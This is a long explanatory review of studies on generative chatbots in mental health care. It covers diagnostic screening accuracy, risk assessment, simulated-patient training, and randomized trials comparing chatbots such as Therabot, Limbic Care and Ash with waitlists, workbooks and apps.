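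Clinicians sort out such cases by interview. The most careful methods are structured interviews such as the MINI and semi-structured ones such as the SCID, which take the clinician through the diagnostic criteria module by module. These interviews require time and expertise (*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, 2026).

A generative chatbot can do some of what an interviewer does. If a person writes "I hardly sleep", it can ask whether they lie awake worrying or feel no need for sleep, which can be a sign of mania. People can answer in their own words and language. A language model can also estimate a symptom score from a conversation transcript, without giving the person a questionnaire.

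*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) tested whether a model could rate symptoms from interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia. The model agreed with human raters about as well as human raters agree with each other, and it could score transcripts that were not in English. It did worse on free-form interviews, where it tended to underestimate symptoms that the person had not mentioned. A model can only score what comes up in the conversation, so the quality of the questions matters as much as the scoring.

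### A referral chatbot in England's health service

Limbic Access, an older, non-generative chatbot, has been studied in tens of thousands of real patients. On the websites of Talking Therapies services, it checks that visitors are eligible and collects their referral details. It then asks whether they would like to answer some clinical questions, and about 97% agree. They describe their problem in free text and complete the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a few other questionnaires. According to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, machine learning infers the most likely diagnoses and guides the questions. Clinicians receive a report, along with an alert if the patient is at acute risk, but still carry out the assessment themselves.

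Rollwage and colleagues, some of whom developed the chatbot, compared 21,568 patients who used it with 43,294 who came to the same nine services by other routes, such as telephone, web form or their GP.

| | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of clinical assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for first treatment session | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
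| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

The shorter assessments saved nearly 4,600 hours in total, about as much time as four therapists spend in sessions in a year. Some of this saving came from the services booking shorter appointments for people whose answers suggested a simple or mild problem.

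The doubled recovery rate is harder to attribute to a referral tool. Patients chose their own route, and the researchers had no demographic information about those who did not use the chatbot. Chatbot users also had slightly milder problems on average, and the researchers adjusted for this only by the level of treatment each patient received. Among chatbot users who skipped the clinical questions, 46.9% recovered, compared with 58.7% of those who answered them. Nearly two-thirds of the gap between the chatbot and other routes was therefore present even when clinicians received no extra information, which suggests that differences between the patients explain much of it. However, only 153 of the patients who skipped the questions had finished treatment.

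Rollwage and colleagues argue against this explanation by citing a related study, in which services that adopted the chatbot had higher overall recovery rates than similar services that did not. This is better evidence of some benefit, because patients choosing different routes within a service could not change its overall rate, but it does not establish a benefit as large as a doubling.

The chatbot also seems to have brought in more people. Limbic reports in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* that referrals rose by 15% in services using the chatbot and 6% in comparison services. Referrals rose by 29% among ethnic minorities, including 40% among Black and 39% among Asian patients, and by 179% among non-binary people, who were probably a small group to begin with. Users commented that they did not have to deal with a person and that the chatbot helped them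 see they needed treatment.

Extra referrals can use up much of the time a chatbot saves on assessments. Suppose a service had 1,000 referrals before adopting the chatbot, and that a third of its patients now use it, as in Rollwage and colleagues' sample. Shorter assessments would save about 80 hours. The 90 referrals gained beyond the growth in comparison services would take at least 60 hours to assess, and those patients would then need treatment too. Wigmore reports in *City academic authors Nature Medicine article* that Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, said in a commentary on the study that further research must ensure that better access leads to good treatment and outcomes for everyone.

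### What counts as a correct answer?

*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, reports that language models flagged 84% to 93% of people with depression or anxiety (sensitivity) and cleared 80% to 96% of people without them (specificity). It also found that chatbots agreed well with standard questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, with a coefficient of 0.70 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

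These figures depend on how each study decided who was ill. If the standard is a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, a chatbot can at best reproduce the result of a free form that takes a few minutes. This might still help if people won't fill in forms, or if they are already talking to the chatbot. A clinician's diagnosis is a harder standard to meet. *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* compared a conversational depression screen with both standards. The screen's scores correlated strongly with the PHQ-9 and agreed well with diagnoses. The researchers still advised treating a positive result as a reason for further assessment rather than as a diagnosis.

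A separate study, *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, had a chatbot interview people using the criteria in the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5. The study compared the chatbot's conclusions with the diagnoses participants said clinicians had given them. The chatbot matched these diagnoses more closely than standard rating scales did for depression, bipolar disorder, autism and obsessive-compulsive disorder. It did not differ significantly from the scales for five other conditions, including generalized anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Reported diagnoses are an imperfect standard because people may misremember them or have recovered since.

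Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*. They gave five language models transcripts of interviews with 555 people, all of whom had also had a SCID interview with a trained clinician. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 86% across models and conditions. The table compares the best result for each condition with the accuracy of giving everyone the same answer, "yes" for "any disorder" and "no" for every other condition.

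| Condition | Share of people who had it | Best model's accuracy | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 14.6% | 86% | 85% |
| PTSD | 22.5% | 81% | 77% |
| Anxiety disorder | 27.0% | 72% | 73% |
| Any current disorder | 51.7% | 65% | 52% |

An accuracy of 86% means little for a condition that 85% of people don't have, because diagnosing no one would be 85% accurate. But the models were more useful than they appear in the table, because diagnosing no one would miss everyone who is ill.

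The task was also difficult because the interviewers asked about stressful experiences, coping and support, and never directly about symptoms. Three of the five models were small "Mini" versions of OpenAI's models, and larger ones might do better. When one model missed someone with PTSD or an anxiety disorder, its explanation often listed clear symptoms but also mentioned that the person was coping, was still working or had supportive friends. Someone who has nightmares and panic attacks but keeps working could therefore go unnoticed.

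All five models identified depression more accurately in men than in women. The most accurate model reached 91% for men and 82% for women. Part of the difference may be due to how common depression was in each group, since a model that mostly answers "no" will be right more often in a group with fewer cases.

### How much depends on the choice of model

Human raters have had similar problems. In a study from 1971, psychiatrists from the United States and Britain watched identical recordings of interviews but judged them differently, and the profession later adopted explicit criteria and structured interviews. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) describes this history and applies a similar test to language models.

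Lin combined 11 openly available models with different prompts, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", then had each score the same 189 interviews. Each rater estimated the interviewee's score on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about self-harm, and flagged anyone who scored 10 or more. The interviewees had also filled in the questionnaire themselves.

The choice of model accounted for 30% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people accounted for only 10.5%. Many of the raters were too poor for a clinic to use. But 540 ranked people reasonably well, giving a person with a positive questionnaire a higher score than a person with a negative one at least 70% of the time. Two raters picked at random from these 540 still reached opposite decisions about 40% of people.

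Most of this disagreement arose because some raters gave consistently higher scores than others. Two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally good at ranking people but flagged very different numbers of them. In a group of 100 people, 30 of whom had a positive questionnaire result, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30. Mistral would flag 80 and miss only one, but 51 of those flagged would have a negative result. Small technical choices also had large effects. The models answered some prompts with letters, and when Lin reversed the letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points.

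A clinic can correct much of this. Lin used the questionnaires of 40 participants to reset each rater's threshold so that it flagged about the right number of people. Among the remaining participants, accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. Resetting the threshold could not remove the remaining disagreement, which was about which people were ill. A model's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many people it will flag in a particular clinic.

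### What happens when 1,000 people take the test

In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) pooled results on the accuracy of general-purpose models. They estimated that GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 77% for depression, anxiety, PTSD and suicide risk combined. This estimate came from only four results, which varied so much that the sensitivity in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 100%. Of the 66 studies in their wider review, 37 used written or simulated cases and 22 used existing records. Only seven tested a model in live use, and two of these concerned screening or diagnosis.

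Even a more accurate test would be hard to use with large numbers of people. Suppose a clinic gives 1,000 people a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. The table compares the results if 100 of them are ill with the results if only 10 are. It assumes that everyone the test flags needs a 54-minute clinical assessment, the average for patients who did not use Limbic's chatbot.

| | 100 of 1,000 are ill | 10 of 1,000 are ill |
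|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 85 | about 9 |
| Ill people missed | 15 | 1 or 2 |
| Healthy people flagged | 135 | about 149 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 39% | 5% |
| Clinician time to assess everyone flagged | about 200 hours | about 140 hours |
| Clinician time for each ill person found | 2.3 hours | 17 hours |

The test is equally accurate in both groups, but the second has many more false alarms for each true case because nearly everyone in it is healthy and the test wrongly flags 15% of healthy people. Finding the nine ill people takes about 140 hours of assessments, more than the 108 hours it would take to give each of them 12 sessions of therapy. Screening in such a group could therefore use up the hours it was meant to free. With the pooled figures for GPT-4, the test would flag about 236 people to find eight.

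A clinic could give everyone who tests positive a second test. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, it would cut the number flagged in the second group from about 157 to about 30, of whom seven would be ill. But two language models may make the same mistakes. In Lin's study, when each rater flagged the same number of people, the raters agreed more with one another than with the questionnaire.

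False alarms are less of a problem among people who have come for help, as Limbic's patients had, because many of them are ill. They are a much bigger problem for a company that scans every conversation on a general-purpose chatbot. If 0.15% of users are in severe distress, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a test with 85% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 15,000 of every 100,000 users, and only about one in 120 of those flagged would be in severe distress. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more people in danger.

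### Assessing risk of harm

People often hint at danger rather than state it. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models assess the risk of suicide and self-harm, partner violence, and substance misuse. The researchers surveyed 180 people who had experienced one of these and turned each person's answers into a short written case. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both released before 2025, identified the right kind of risk in every case. GPT-4's severity ratings matched the person's own 84% of the time on average, and Claude's did 81% of the time. Both did worst on suicide and self-harm, at 80% and 78% respectively.

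The test conditions were easy because every case described a single type of danger in clear prose. No case described a person at no risk, so the results don't measure false alarms. Later, 111 of the people read the cases based on their own lives and rated their accuracy at an average of only 3.2 out of 5. A model could therefore assess a written case correctly and still misjudge the person it was based on.

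Assessing people through conversation is harder. In an earlier study, Amanda, a generative chatbot for relationship and mental health problems, recognized only a minority of the risks that a human reader found. Vowels and colleagues therefore added a second model that monitored the conversation for signs of danger. When it found any, a third model took over and worked through a set list of questions. Research assistants then played 40 characters based on the survey answers.

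The chatbot asked all the required questions about suicide and self-harm, 95% of those about partner violence and 87% of those about substance misuse. It skipped some because it was responding to what the person had just said. When one person said they felt unsafe in their relationship, the chatbot turned to helping them feel safer and never finished the assessment. When others said they had stopped using a drug, it sometimes did not ask how long ago. A fixed form would have asked every question, but it would not have responded to the person who felt unsafe.

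Vowels and colleagues note that even clinicians' structured professional judgment predicts suicide only modestly well. A chatbot that matched clinicians would therefore still miss many people who go on to harm themselves. How chatbots should respond to someone in crisis is a separate problem from recognizing the crisis.

### Practicing on simulated patients

In a psychiatric intake interview, the clinician has to gain the patient's trust while working out a diagnosis. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother et al., October 2026) describes how a team led by Google DeepMind and including Torous trained a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to conduct these interviews. The team used reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a model to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

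A language model wrote about 48,000 fictional patients for training, each with a diagnosis, a history and a personality. Another model played the patient, who might hold back important facts until the trainee model earned their trust or asked the right question. At the end of the interview, the trainee model submitted possible diagnoses and a treatment plan, and a further model graded its work. Clinicians did not check the fictional patients individually.

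The researchers then compared the trained model with the original, giving both the same instructions. In 60 scenarios, psychiatrists played a patient in text conversations with each model, without knowing which one they were talking to. Other psychiatrists graded the transcripts.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (maximum 5) | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33% | 68% |
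| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment plan | 27% | 47% |
| Median number of turns by the interviewer | 8 | 60 |

The trained model had the better transcript in 46 of the 60 scenarios, but its average score for clinical skill was only just above "satisfactory". It recommended an inappropriate treatment in 12% of its interviews. The study did not include human interviewers, so it is unclear how a psychiatrist would have scored on the same scale. A distressed patient at home might also give up before the end of a sixty-turn conversation, unlike a psychiatrist playing a patient.

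Schmidgall and colleagues also tested the models on 256 simulated patients designed to provoke mistakes, many of whom hid a crisis behind ordinary complaints. The original model failed to send patients in life-threatening danger to urgent care in 30.5% of scenarios, compared with 12.9% for the trained model. These rates would probably be lower among ordinary patients. Filters cannot fix this weakness, because they can block a dangerous sentence but cannot make the chatbot ask the question that would reveal the danger. The researchers suggest software that keeps the interview open until the chatbot has asked all the essential safety questions, as well as review by a clinician.

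The study also found that testing with simulated patients can mislead. The trained model's advantage was about three times as large when software played the patients and graded the interviews as when psychiatrists did both (2.11 versus 0.71 on a standardized scale). The simulations correctly predicted which model was better overall, but not in which scenarios it would do better. Psychiatrists playing patients may also be easier to interview than real patients, since they may describe symptoms in a textbook way.

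Other research has also used actors instead of patients. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, ChatGPT scored the Hamilton scale, a standard depression rating that clinicians complete, from interviews with ten acted patients. Its total scores were very close to the reference scores, but expert raters did significantly better on ten individual items. Those items may matter to a service deciding what kind of help someone needs, for example if one concerns suicidal thoughts.

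### Voices and changes over time

A text chat leaves out how a person sounds and moves, which matters in diagnosing some conditions. For instance, slow speech can be a sign of depression, and slurred speech a sign of intoxication. Some companies therefore want to screen people by analyzing recordings of their voices.

The company Kintsugi described its software at a meeting of FDA advisers in November 2025. According to the agency's summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the software screens for depression and anxiety during routine conversations. Kintsugi's chief executive, Grace Chang, said that the company had checked the software against structured clinical interviews in blinded trials and would soon apply for marketing authorization. A structured interview is a stronger standard than a questionnaire, but the summary gives no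 accuracy figures. Screening during routine conversations would reach many people who had not asked for help, so most positive results could be false even if the test were fairly accurate.

Language models may be better suited to monitoring than to screening. Leung and colleagues describe a study in which a model estimated symptoms from the health records of patients taking clozapine, an antipsychotic drug, and the estimates reflected the patients' improvement. In another study, a model's ratings of short written answers predicted whether people's depression would soon get worse.

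The errors Lin found matter less when the same model assesses the same person repeatedly. If it scores everyone four points too high in both January and March, the change between the two scores will still be right. This works only if the model stays the same. When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different software, a median of 21% of its screening decisions changed. If a company made a similar switch during someone's treatment, the person could appear to get better or worse when their symptoms hadn't changed.

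## Do generative chatbots relieve symptoms, and do they do better than apps?

People who use a generative chatbot for a few weeks usually end up less depressed than people who get nothing. When researchers gave the comparison group an alternative, such as a workbook, the difference mostly disappeared. Trials of apps and web courses showed much the same pattern, so a fair comparison of chatbots and apps should use the same kind of control group for both.

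### Chatbots against a waitlist

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth team trained on expert-written dialogues. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published the trial in NEJM AI in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults through ads on Meta's platforms and used screening to sort them into groups with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, according to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. Screening is weaker evidence of illness than a clinician's interview, though Dartmouth describes the participants as diagnosed.

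The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist, then measured symptoms after four and eight weeks. The table shows the four-week results. Each row uses a different questionnaire, so only the last column can be compared across rows.

| Symptoms | Average fall with Therabot | Average fall on the waitlist | Gap divided by the spread of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 6.1 points | 2.6 points | 0.58 |
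| Generalized anxiety | 2.3 points | 0.1 points | 0.58 |
| Eating disorder concerns | 9.8 points | 1.7 points | 0.57 |

Heinz and colleagues reported larger effect sizes, from 0.63 to 0.90, because they calculated them from odds ratios in a statistical model. The simpler method, dividing the difference between groups by the spread of scores, gives 0.57 or 0.58 at four weeks and 0.44 to 0.62 at eight. The benefit is still medium-sized by this method, and these lower figures are safer to compare with the results of app trials.

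Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and sent about 260 messages each. National Elf Service reports three explanations the researchers offered for the benefit: Therabot drew on proven therapies, people could use it at any time, and it could hold an open-ended conversation. The trial compared Therabot with a waitlist, so it could not test any of these explanations. Participants also knew they were getting treatment, the app prompted them daily, and staff read their messages and contacted some of them, all of which could have helped.

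Heinz and colleagues also argued that companion chatbots can be very engaging but lack the training and testing needed to treat clinical symptoms (quoted in Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025). In a small trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026), Kuta, Novak and colleagues tested whether a purpose-built chatbot has an advantage over a general-purpose one. They analyzed data from 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, 44 had sessions with ChatMind, a generative chatbot that helps people set goals and find small steps toward them. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires.

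PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than in the questionnaire group (effect size 0.47), and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (effect size 0.44). Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire. ChatMind and ChatGPT had almost the same effect on the PHQ-9, but the groups were so small that either chatbot could be moderately better.

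Only 60% to 65% of each group completed the final questionnaires. With ChatGPT, 62% of people had all nine conversations, compared with 39% with ChatMind. Kuta and colleagues suggest that ChatMind's fixed session format and the promo code needed to open it discouraged people. The questionnaire group was in effect a waitlist, because its members could use ChatMind afterward. Its average PHQ-9 score rose by 0.6 points, which accounts for about a quarter of each chatbot's apparent benefit. The researchers recruited some of the participants through VOS, a wellness app owned by the same company as ChatMind.

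Access to a chatbot does not always help, even over a much longer period. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which new and expectant mothers with access to a generative chatbot had no less anxiety or depression over a year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports the same result for what seems to be the same study. Shroff calls the tool a health chatbot, so it may have offered less treatment than Therabot. About one in eight women have depressive symptoms around the time of birth, so if the study admitted mothers regardless of symptoms, most would have had little to improve.

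### The same lessons without the conversation

A waitlist trial measures the effect of getting help at all. To find out what the conversation adds, researchers have to give both groups the same therapy content but let only one talk to a chatbot. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Limbic Care, an app from the company whose referral chatbot many English clinics use.

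The researchers recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. None were in therapy. The app group could chat freely, do CBT exercises in conversation, or have a "guided session" in which software explored a problem and chose an exercise to suit it. The comparison group got a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises in the same order. They paid participants to fill in weekly surveys but not to use the materials.

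| Over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 322 | 209 |
| Average number of times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Average time spent | 61 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Average fall in PHQ-9 | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Average fall in GAD-7 | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Reported any adverse event | 37% | 38% |

People spent almost four times as long with the chatbot but did no better. The trial was large enough that its confidence intervals rule out a difference of more than about one point in either direction on either questionnaire over six weeks. About 17% of each group did not complete the last survey.

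The safety results were also similar. The app group reported 190 adverse events, including illnesses and family conflicts, and only one was a complaint about the app, for failing to relieve stress at work. None of the events were classified as serious. But people who said they were at risk of harming themselves could not join, so the trial provides little evidence about how the app would handle a crisis.

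The results may have been equal because neither tool did much. Scores may have fallen because people join such studies when they feel worse than usual. Therabot's waitlist group, which got no treatment, improved by 2.6 points on the PHQ-9 in four weeks, about as much as both groups here, although the waitlist group probably started out more depressed. McFadyen and colleagues think the tools did help, partly because both groups improved more than waitlist groups usually do. They also found that people who spent longer with either the app or the workbook improved faster, but this could also happen if people who were already recovering had more energy for exercises.

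Another explanation is that an hour of use over six weeks is too little for the chatbot's advantages to matter. Therabot's users spent six times as long in their first weeks, and only a minority of Limbic Care's users tried its guided sessions, the part most like therapy. People who did more of these sessions had larger falls in anxiety but not in depression. However, they chose to do the sessions. The researchers also ran this analysis after seeing that the two groups had equal results, and they didn't correct for the number of comparisons. A trial that randomly assigned people to guided sessions or open chat could test whether the sessions themselves help.

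*GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer pilot, separates the effect of conversation from that of therapeutic structure. It taught 45 university students mindfulness skills from dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), a treatment that teaches people to manage intense emotions. All had the same lessons on a website for 30 days. One group had only the website, another could also ask a general chatbot questions, and a third also had a chatbot that set up practice situations from the student's own life and gave feedback on how they applied the skill.

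Students followed the recommended schedule in 71% of weeks with the DBT chatbot, 53% with the website alone and 42% with the general chatbot. An open-ended chatbot may not encourage regular practice unless it gives people something specific to do, though the groups were too small to be sure. Mindfulness, difficulty managing emotions and daily mood did not differ significantly between the groups, but with about 15 students in each, the trial could reliably detect only very large effects of about one standard deviation. Messages to the DBT chatbot became more positive in tone than messages to the general one, but the researchers warn that tone does not measure how a person feels. The trial excluded students with more severe depression or any suicidal thoughts, so the participants had less room to improve.

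### A year with Ash

Ash, a consumer app from the company Slingshot AI, has been studied for longer, but without a comparison group. Its developers further trained a general language model on more than 900,000 hours of anonymized mental health conversations. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7. An updated version of the study covers up to 12 months.

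By week 10, Ash users' depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and their anxiety by 0.79, and both were still about that much lower after a year. These figures measure change from people's own earlier scores, so they aren't comparable with the 0.28 for apps, which is a difference between two groups. Participants started with an average PHQ-9 score of 15.5 and a standard deviation of almost 5, so their depression scores fell by roughly 4.6 points. Therabot's waitlist group improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks. Ash may well have helped, but most of the improvement could have happened without it.

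Individual results varied widely around the average. Hull and colleagues grouped participants by how their symptoms and social lives changed over the first 10 weeks: 57% did not respond, 37% improved and 6% improved rapidly. At six weeks, about 2% had become clearly worse on each questionnaire, although only 217 of the 299 participants had scores at that point.

The study also left out people who never came back, because it included only those who filled in at least one later questionnaire. Even among those included, use dropped over time. The table shows how many participants had at least one session in each period.

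| Period | Share who used Ash |
|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | 99% |
| Weeks 5 and 6 | 72% |
| Weeks 7 to 10 | 54% |
| Weeks 11 to 26 | 42% |
| Weeks 27 to 52 | 35% |

The last row counts anyone who opened Ash even once in six months as a user, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the much lower 3.3% of users who open the median mental health app on day 30. In the second half of the year, the median participant sent no messages.

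Software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians who reviewed them agreed that Ash had directed the user to appropriate help in every one. Clinicians also checked 1,200 random sessions for crises the software had missed and found none. Even so, the software could have missed a crisis in as many as one of every 400 sessions, or about 18 across the whole study. Hull and colleagues excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe substance problems, who would need this safeguard most.

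Several other chatbots are at the same stage or an earlier one. Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues (2025) gave the Wayhaven chatbot to 50 students with no comparison group (*Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness*). Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people incentives to use an early chatbot from the company Spring Health for about an hour a week over two weeks (*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*). Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026) studied students who used a chatbot alongside group CBT (*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*). Pilots like these can show whether people are willing to use a product, but not how much it helps them.

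### The bond with a chatbot

In ordinary therapy, patients tend to improve more when they feel that they and their therapist trust each other and agree on goals. Psychologists call this relationship the working alliance and measure it with a questionnaire. Generative chatbots score surprisingly well on it. According to Dartmouth, Therabot's users could trust and communicate with it to a degree comparable with a mental health professional. After six weeks, Ash's users rated their alliance with it 3.96 out of 5 on average.

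Even the randomized Therabot trial relied on relationship scores from other studies to compare the chatbot with human therapists, because its waitlist group had no therapist to rate. Participants in those studies had met a person face to face and may have judged the relationship by a different standard.

Hull and colleagues consider Ash's score higher than those of rule-based chatbots. But in the only direct test, a randomized comparison of scripted and generative versions of Woebot, users rated both 3.9 for bond. People may feel close to a chatbot even if it doesn't compose its own replies.

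Among Ash's users, a stronger bond with the chatbot in week two was associated with greater improvement by week six and accounted for about a tenth of the variation in scores. This fits research on human therapy, but it does not prove that the bond causes improvement, because early improvement could also make people feel warmer toward the chatbot. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health*, studied the chatbot Clare for eight weeks. Earlier data from 527 people who had signed up for Clare themselves suggested that they formed a bond with it soon after they began.

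### Session quality and the therapist comparison

Limbic has claimed that its AI can outperform therapists, based on a randomized study in *Nature Medicine* that the company summarizes in Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. The study measured the quality of single sessions and did not test whether they led to recovery.

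The researchers randomly assigned 227 volunteers to a language model alone, the same model wrapped in Limbic's software, or a licensed CBT therapist. The language model was GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3. *AI Outperformed Therapists*, an article from the mental health care provider Emora Health, adds that the participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, that each had one session by text, and that six therapists conducted the human-led sessions. Then 22 expert clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, the standard measure of how well a therapist practices CBT, for example in helping a patient examine a belief or keeping to an agenda.

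Sessions with the wrapped models scored 43% higher on average than sessions with the bare models, and higher than the human therapists' sessions on every skill. According to the company, 74.3% of its AI sessions scored above the top 10% of human sessions, presumably meaning above the 90th percentile. However, participants rated the AI and human therapists about equally.

Limbic's software improved all four foundation models by about the same amount. If that result holds, a developer could replace one company's model with another's without losing the benefit, at least as experts judge a single session. But if the researchers divided people evenly, only about 19 talked to each version of each model, too few to rule out sizeable differences between the models.

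The format may also have suited the software. Language models are especially good at polished text, while typing to a stranger for one session removes much of what therapists rely on, including tone of voice and knowledge of the patient. Six therapists are also a small sample of the profession. In a simpler test, reported in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) showed 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists pairs of written answers to real mental health questions, one from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Both groups rated the models' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive, yet 74% of the participants said they would rather go to a human therapist for help.

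Research without Limbic's involvement has produced more modest results. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* reports that 65 students with mild to moderate distress each had a 30-minute session with a chatbot that ran on the researchers' own computers. The chatbot could handle the basic parts of a CBT session but struggled to adapt to the individual student.

Rollwage and colleagues also looked for effects on recovery in 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in everyday life. Some were members of the public in North America, and others were NHS patients who were also seeing a therapist. An AI rater presumably scored most of the transcripts, since clinicians could hardly have read that many. This calls for caution because, in the DeepMind study of psychiatric interviews, simulated patients and software graders exaggerated a model's advantage.

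Among people whose conversations used Limbic's clinical software most, 52% recovered within about 10 weeks, compared with 33% of those with less exposure. The software does most during structured sessions and little during casual chat, so the first group largely consists of people who chose to do therapy exercises. They may have been more motivated or less ill at the start. Limbic Care already used the same kind of software in the randomized trial, and it produced no more improvement than the workbook. Expert ratings of a session, even if accurate, are therefore a poor substitute for measuring symptoms, because a patient may not return after an excellent session or may not do the exercises.

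The ieso program in Britain, which paired a mostly scripted chatbot with human support, did about as well as face-to-face CBT. Palmer and colleagues also compared it with NHS therapy by typed message, which is closer to how the program works. Among participants who followed the program as planned, it was no worse than typed therapy within the study's margin, but it narrowly failed that test when the analysis included everyone who started. The effect size compared with patients on a waiting list was 0.8, but participants were not randomly assigned to groups.

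### Pooling scripted and generative trials

A meta-analysis could show whether generative chatbots do better than scripted ones, but few trials of generative chatbots exist. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 randomized trials with 1,301 participants. Depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations more in the chatbot groups than in the comparison groups (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). The effect on anxiety was close to zero, at 0.03.

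Eight of the chatbots picked from stored replies, and only two generated their own. Those two were tested in Chinese trials that came before Therabot's and had 331 participants in total. One trial lasted a week and compared the chatbot with an e-book, and the other lasted three weeks and used a waitlist. The pooled result therefore mainly reflects scripted chatbots, and two trials this different cannot establish how much generating replies adds.

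The same review does not include the Limbic Care trial, which McFadyen and colleagues published in January 2026. Yuan and colleagues updated their search that August and found no further eligible trials. They may have left out the Limbic Care trial because they excluded pilots, and McFadyen and colleagues describe it partly as a feasibility study. It had more participants than any of the 10 trials in the review and found no benefit over a workbook, so including it would probably have reduced the average effect.

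Other reviews are no more decisive. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* covers 14 studies and reports consistent short-term improvements in depression but mixed results for anxiety. Kuta and colleagues cite evidence that generative chatbots may have larger effects than rule-based ones, and note that a 2025 meta-analysis of young people included only three studies of generative chatbots. Yesil's *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026) summarizes a more recent review that found a modest reduction in depression, but the trials were too weak to show whether the AI itself caused it.

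Woebot Health's experiment with two versions of its product comes closest to isolating the effect of generation, but it did not compare symptoms.

### A fair comparison with apps

The tools are easiest to compare on one questionnaire and against one kind of control group at a time. The table shows how much further PHQ-9 scores fell with each tool than in its comparison group. The figures for web courses come from Karyotaki and colleagues' pooled analysis.

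| Tool | Comparison group | Extra fall in PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided web course | Waitlist | 2.5 points |
| Guided web course | Waitlist | 3.3 points |
| Therabot, with staff monitoring | Waitlist | 3.5 points |
| ChatMind | Questionnaires only | 2.7 points |
| ChatGPT | Questionnaires only | 2.5 points |
| Limbic Care | Workbook with the same lessons | 0 points |

Compared with a waitlist, Therabot reduced depression about as much as a web course with a human guide, while ChatMind and ChatGPT did about as well as a course without one. The web course figures come from thousands of patients, but the chatbot figures come from two trials with fewer than 110 people in any group. Participants also differed in how depressed they were at the start, and more severely depressed people have more room to improve. Still, nothing in the table suggests that talking with a generative chatbot does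 much more for depression than older software did.

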